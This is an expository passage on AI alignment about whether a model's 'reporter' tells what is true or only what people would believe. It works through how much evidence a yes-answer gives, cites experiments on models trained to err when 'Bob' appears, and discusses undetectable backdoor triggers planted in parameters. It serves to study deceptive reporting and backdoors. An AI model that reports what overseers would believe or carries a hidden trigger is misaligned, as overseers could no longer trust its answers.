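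Reporting what people would believe is a correlated proxy for reporting what is true, like matching the rater's beliefs in the chatbot example. Adding cases that people can check only with great effort may not rule out this proxy, because the reporter could learn to report what people would believe after making that effort. A preference for simple reporters might even make the proxy more likely, because translating the predicting network's concepts gets harder as the network becomes more complicated and its concepts less human, while the way people form beliefs stays the same.

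This limits how much a reporter's answer can count as evidence. Suppose a translating reporter answers "yes, the system has the intended goal" 95 percent of the time when this is true and 5 percent of the time when it is false. A reporter that repeats what people would believe says yes 95 percent of the time in both cases, because the system has behaved well in front of them. Let $q$ be the probability that the reporter is a translator. A yes then favors the intended goal over a rival by a factor of

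$$\frac{0.95}{0.05\,q + 0.95\,(1-q)}.$$

If the designers are certain they have a translator, this is 19. If they are 90 percent sure, it is about 6.8, and if they are 50 percent sure, it is 1.9. Even a small doubt about what the reporter learned removes much of the value of its answer.

Later experiments give some reason for optimism about $q$. Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' middle layers could usually recover the correct answer even when the models gave the wrong one, including on questions harder than those the classifiers were trained on. But the researchers could check what the classifiers had learned because they knew the correct answers to all these questions. Designers can't do this when a system has information that no person has.

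Looking inside a network also has limits in principle. Aaronson notes that deciding whether any input makes a given network produce a certain output is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every network. He also discusses an argument by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues that, in certain kinds of model, someone could hide a trigger in the parameters so well that finding it would be as hard as breaking a code. Other researchers have since pointed out technical problems with that argument. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would hide a trigger so thoroughly, so this danger mainly concerns triggers planted on purpose.
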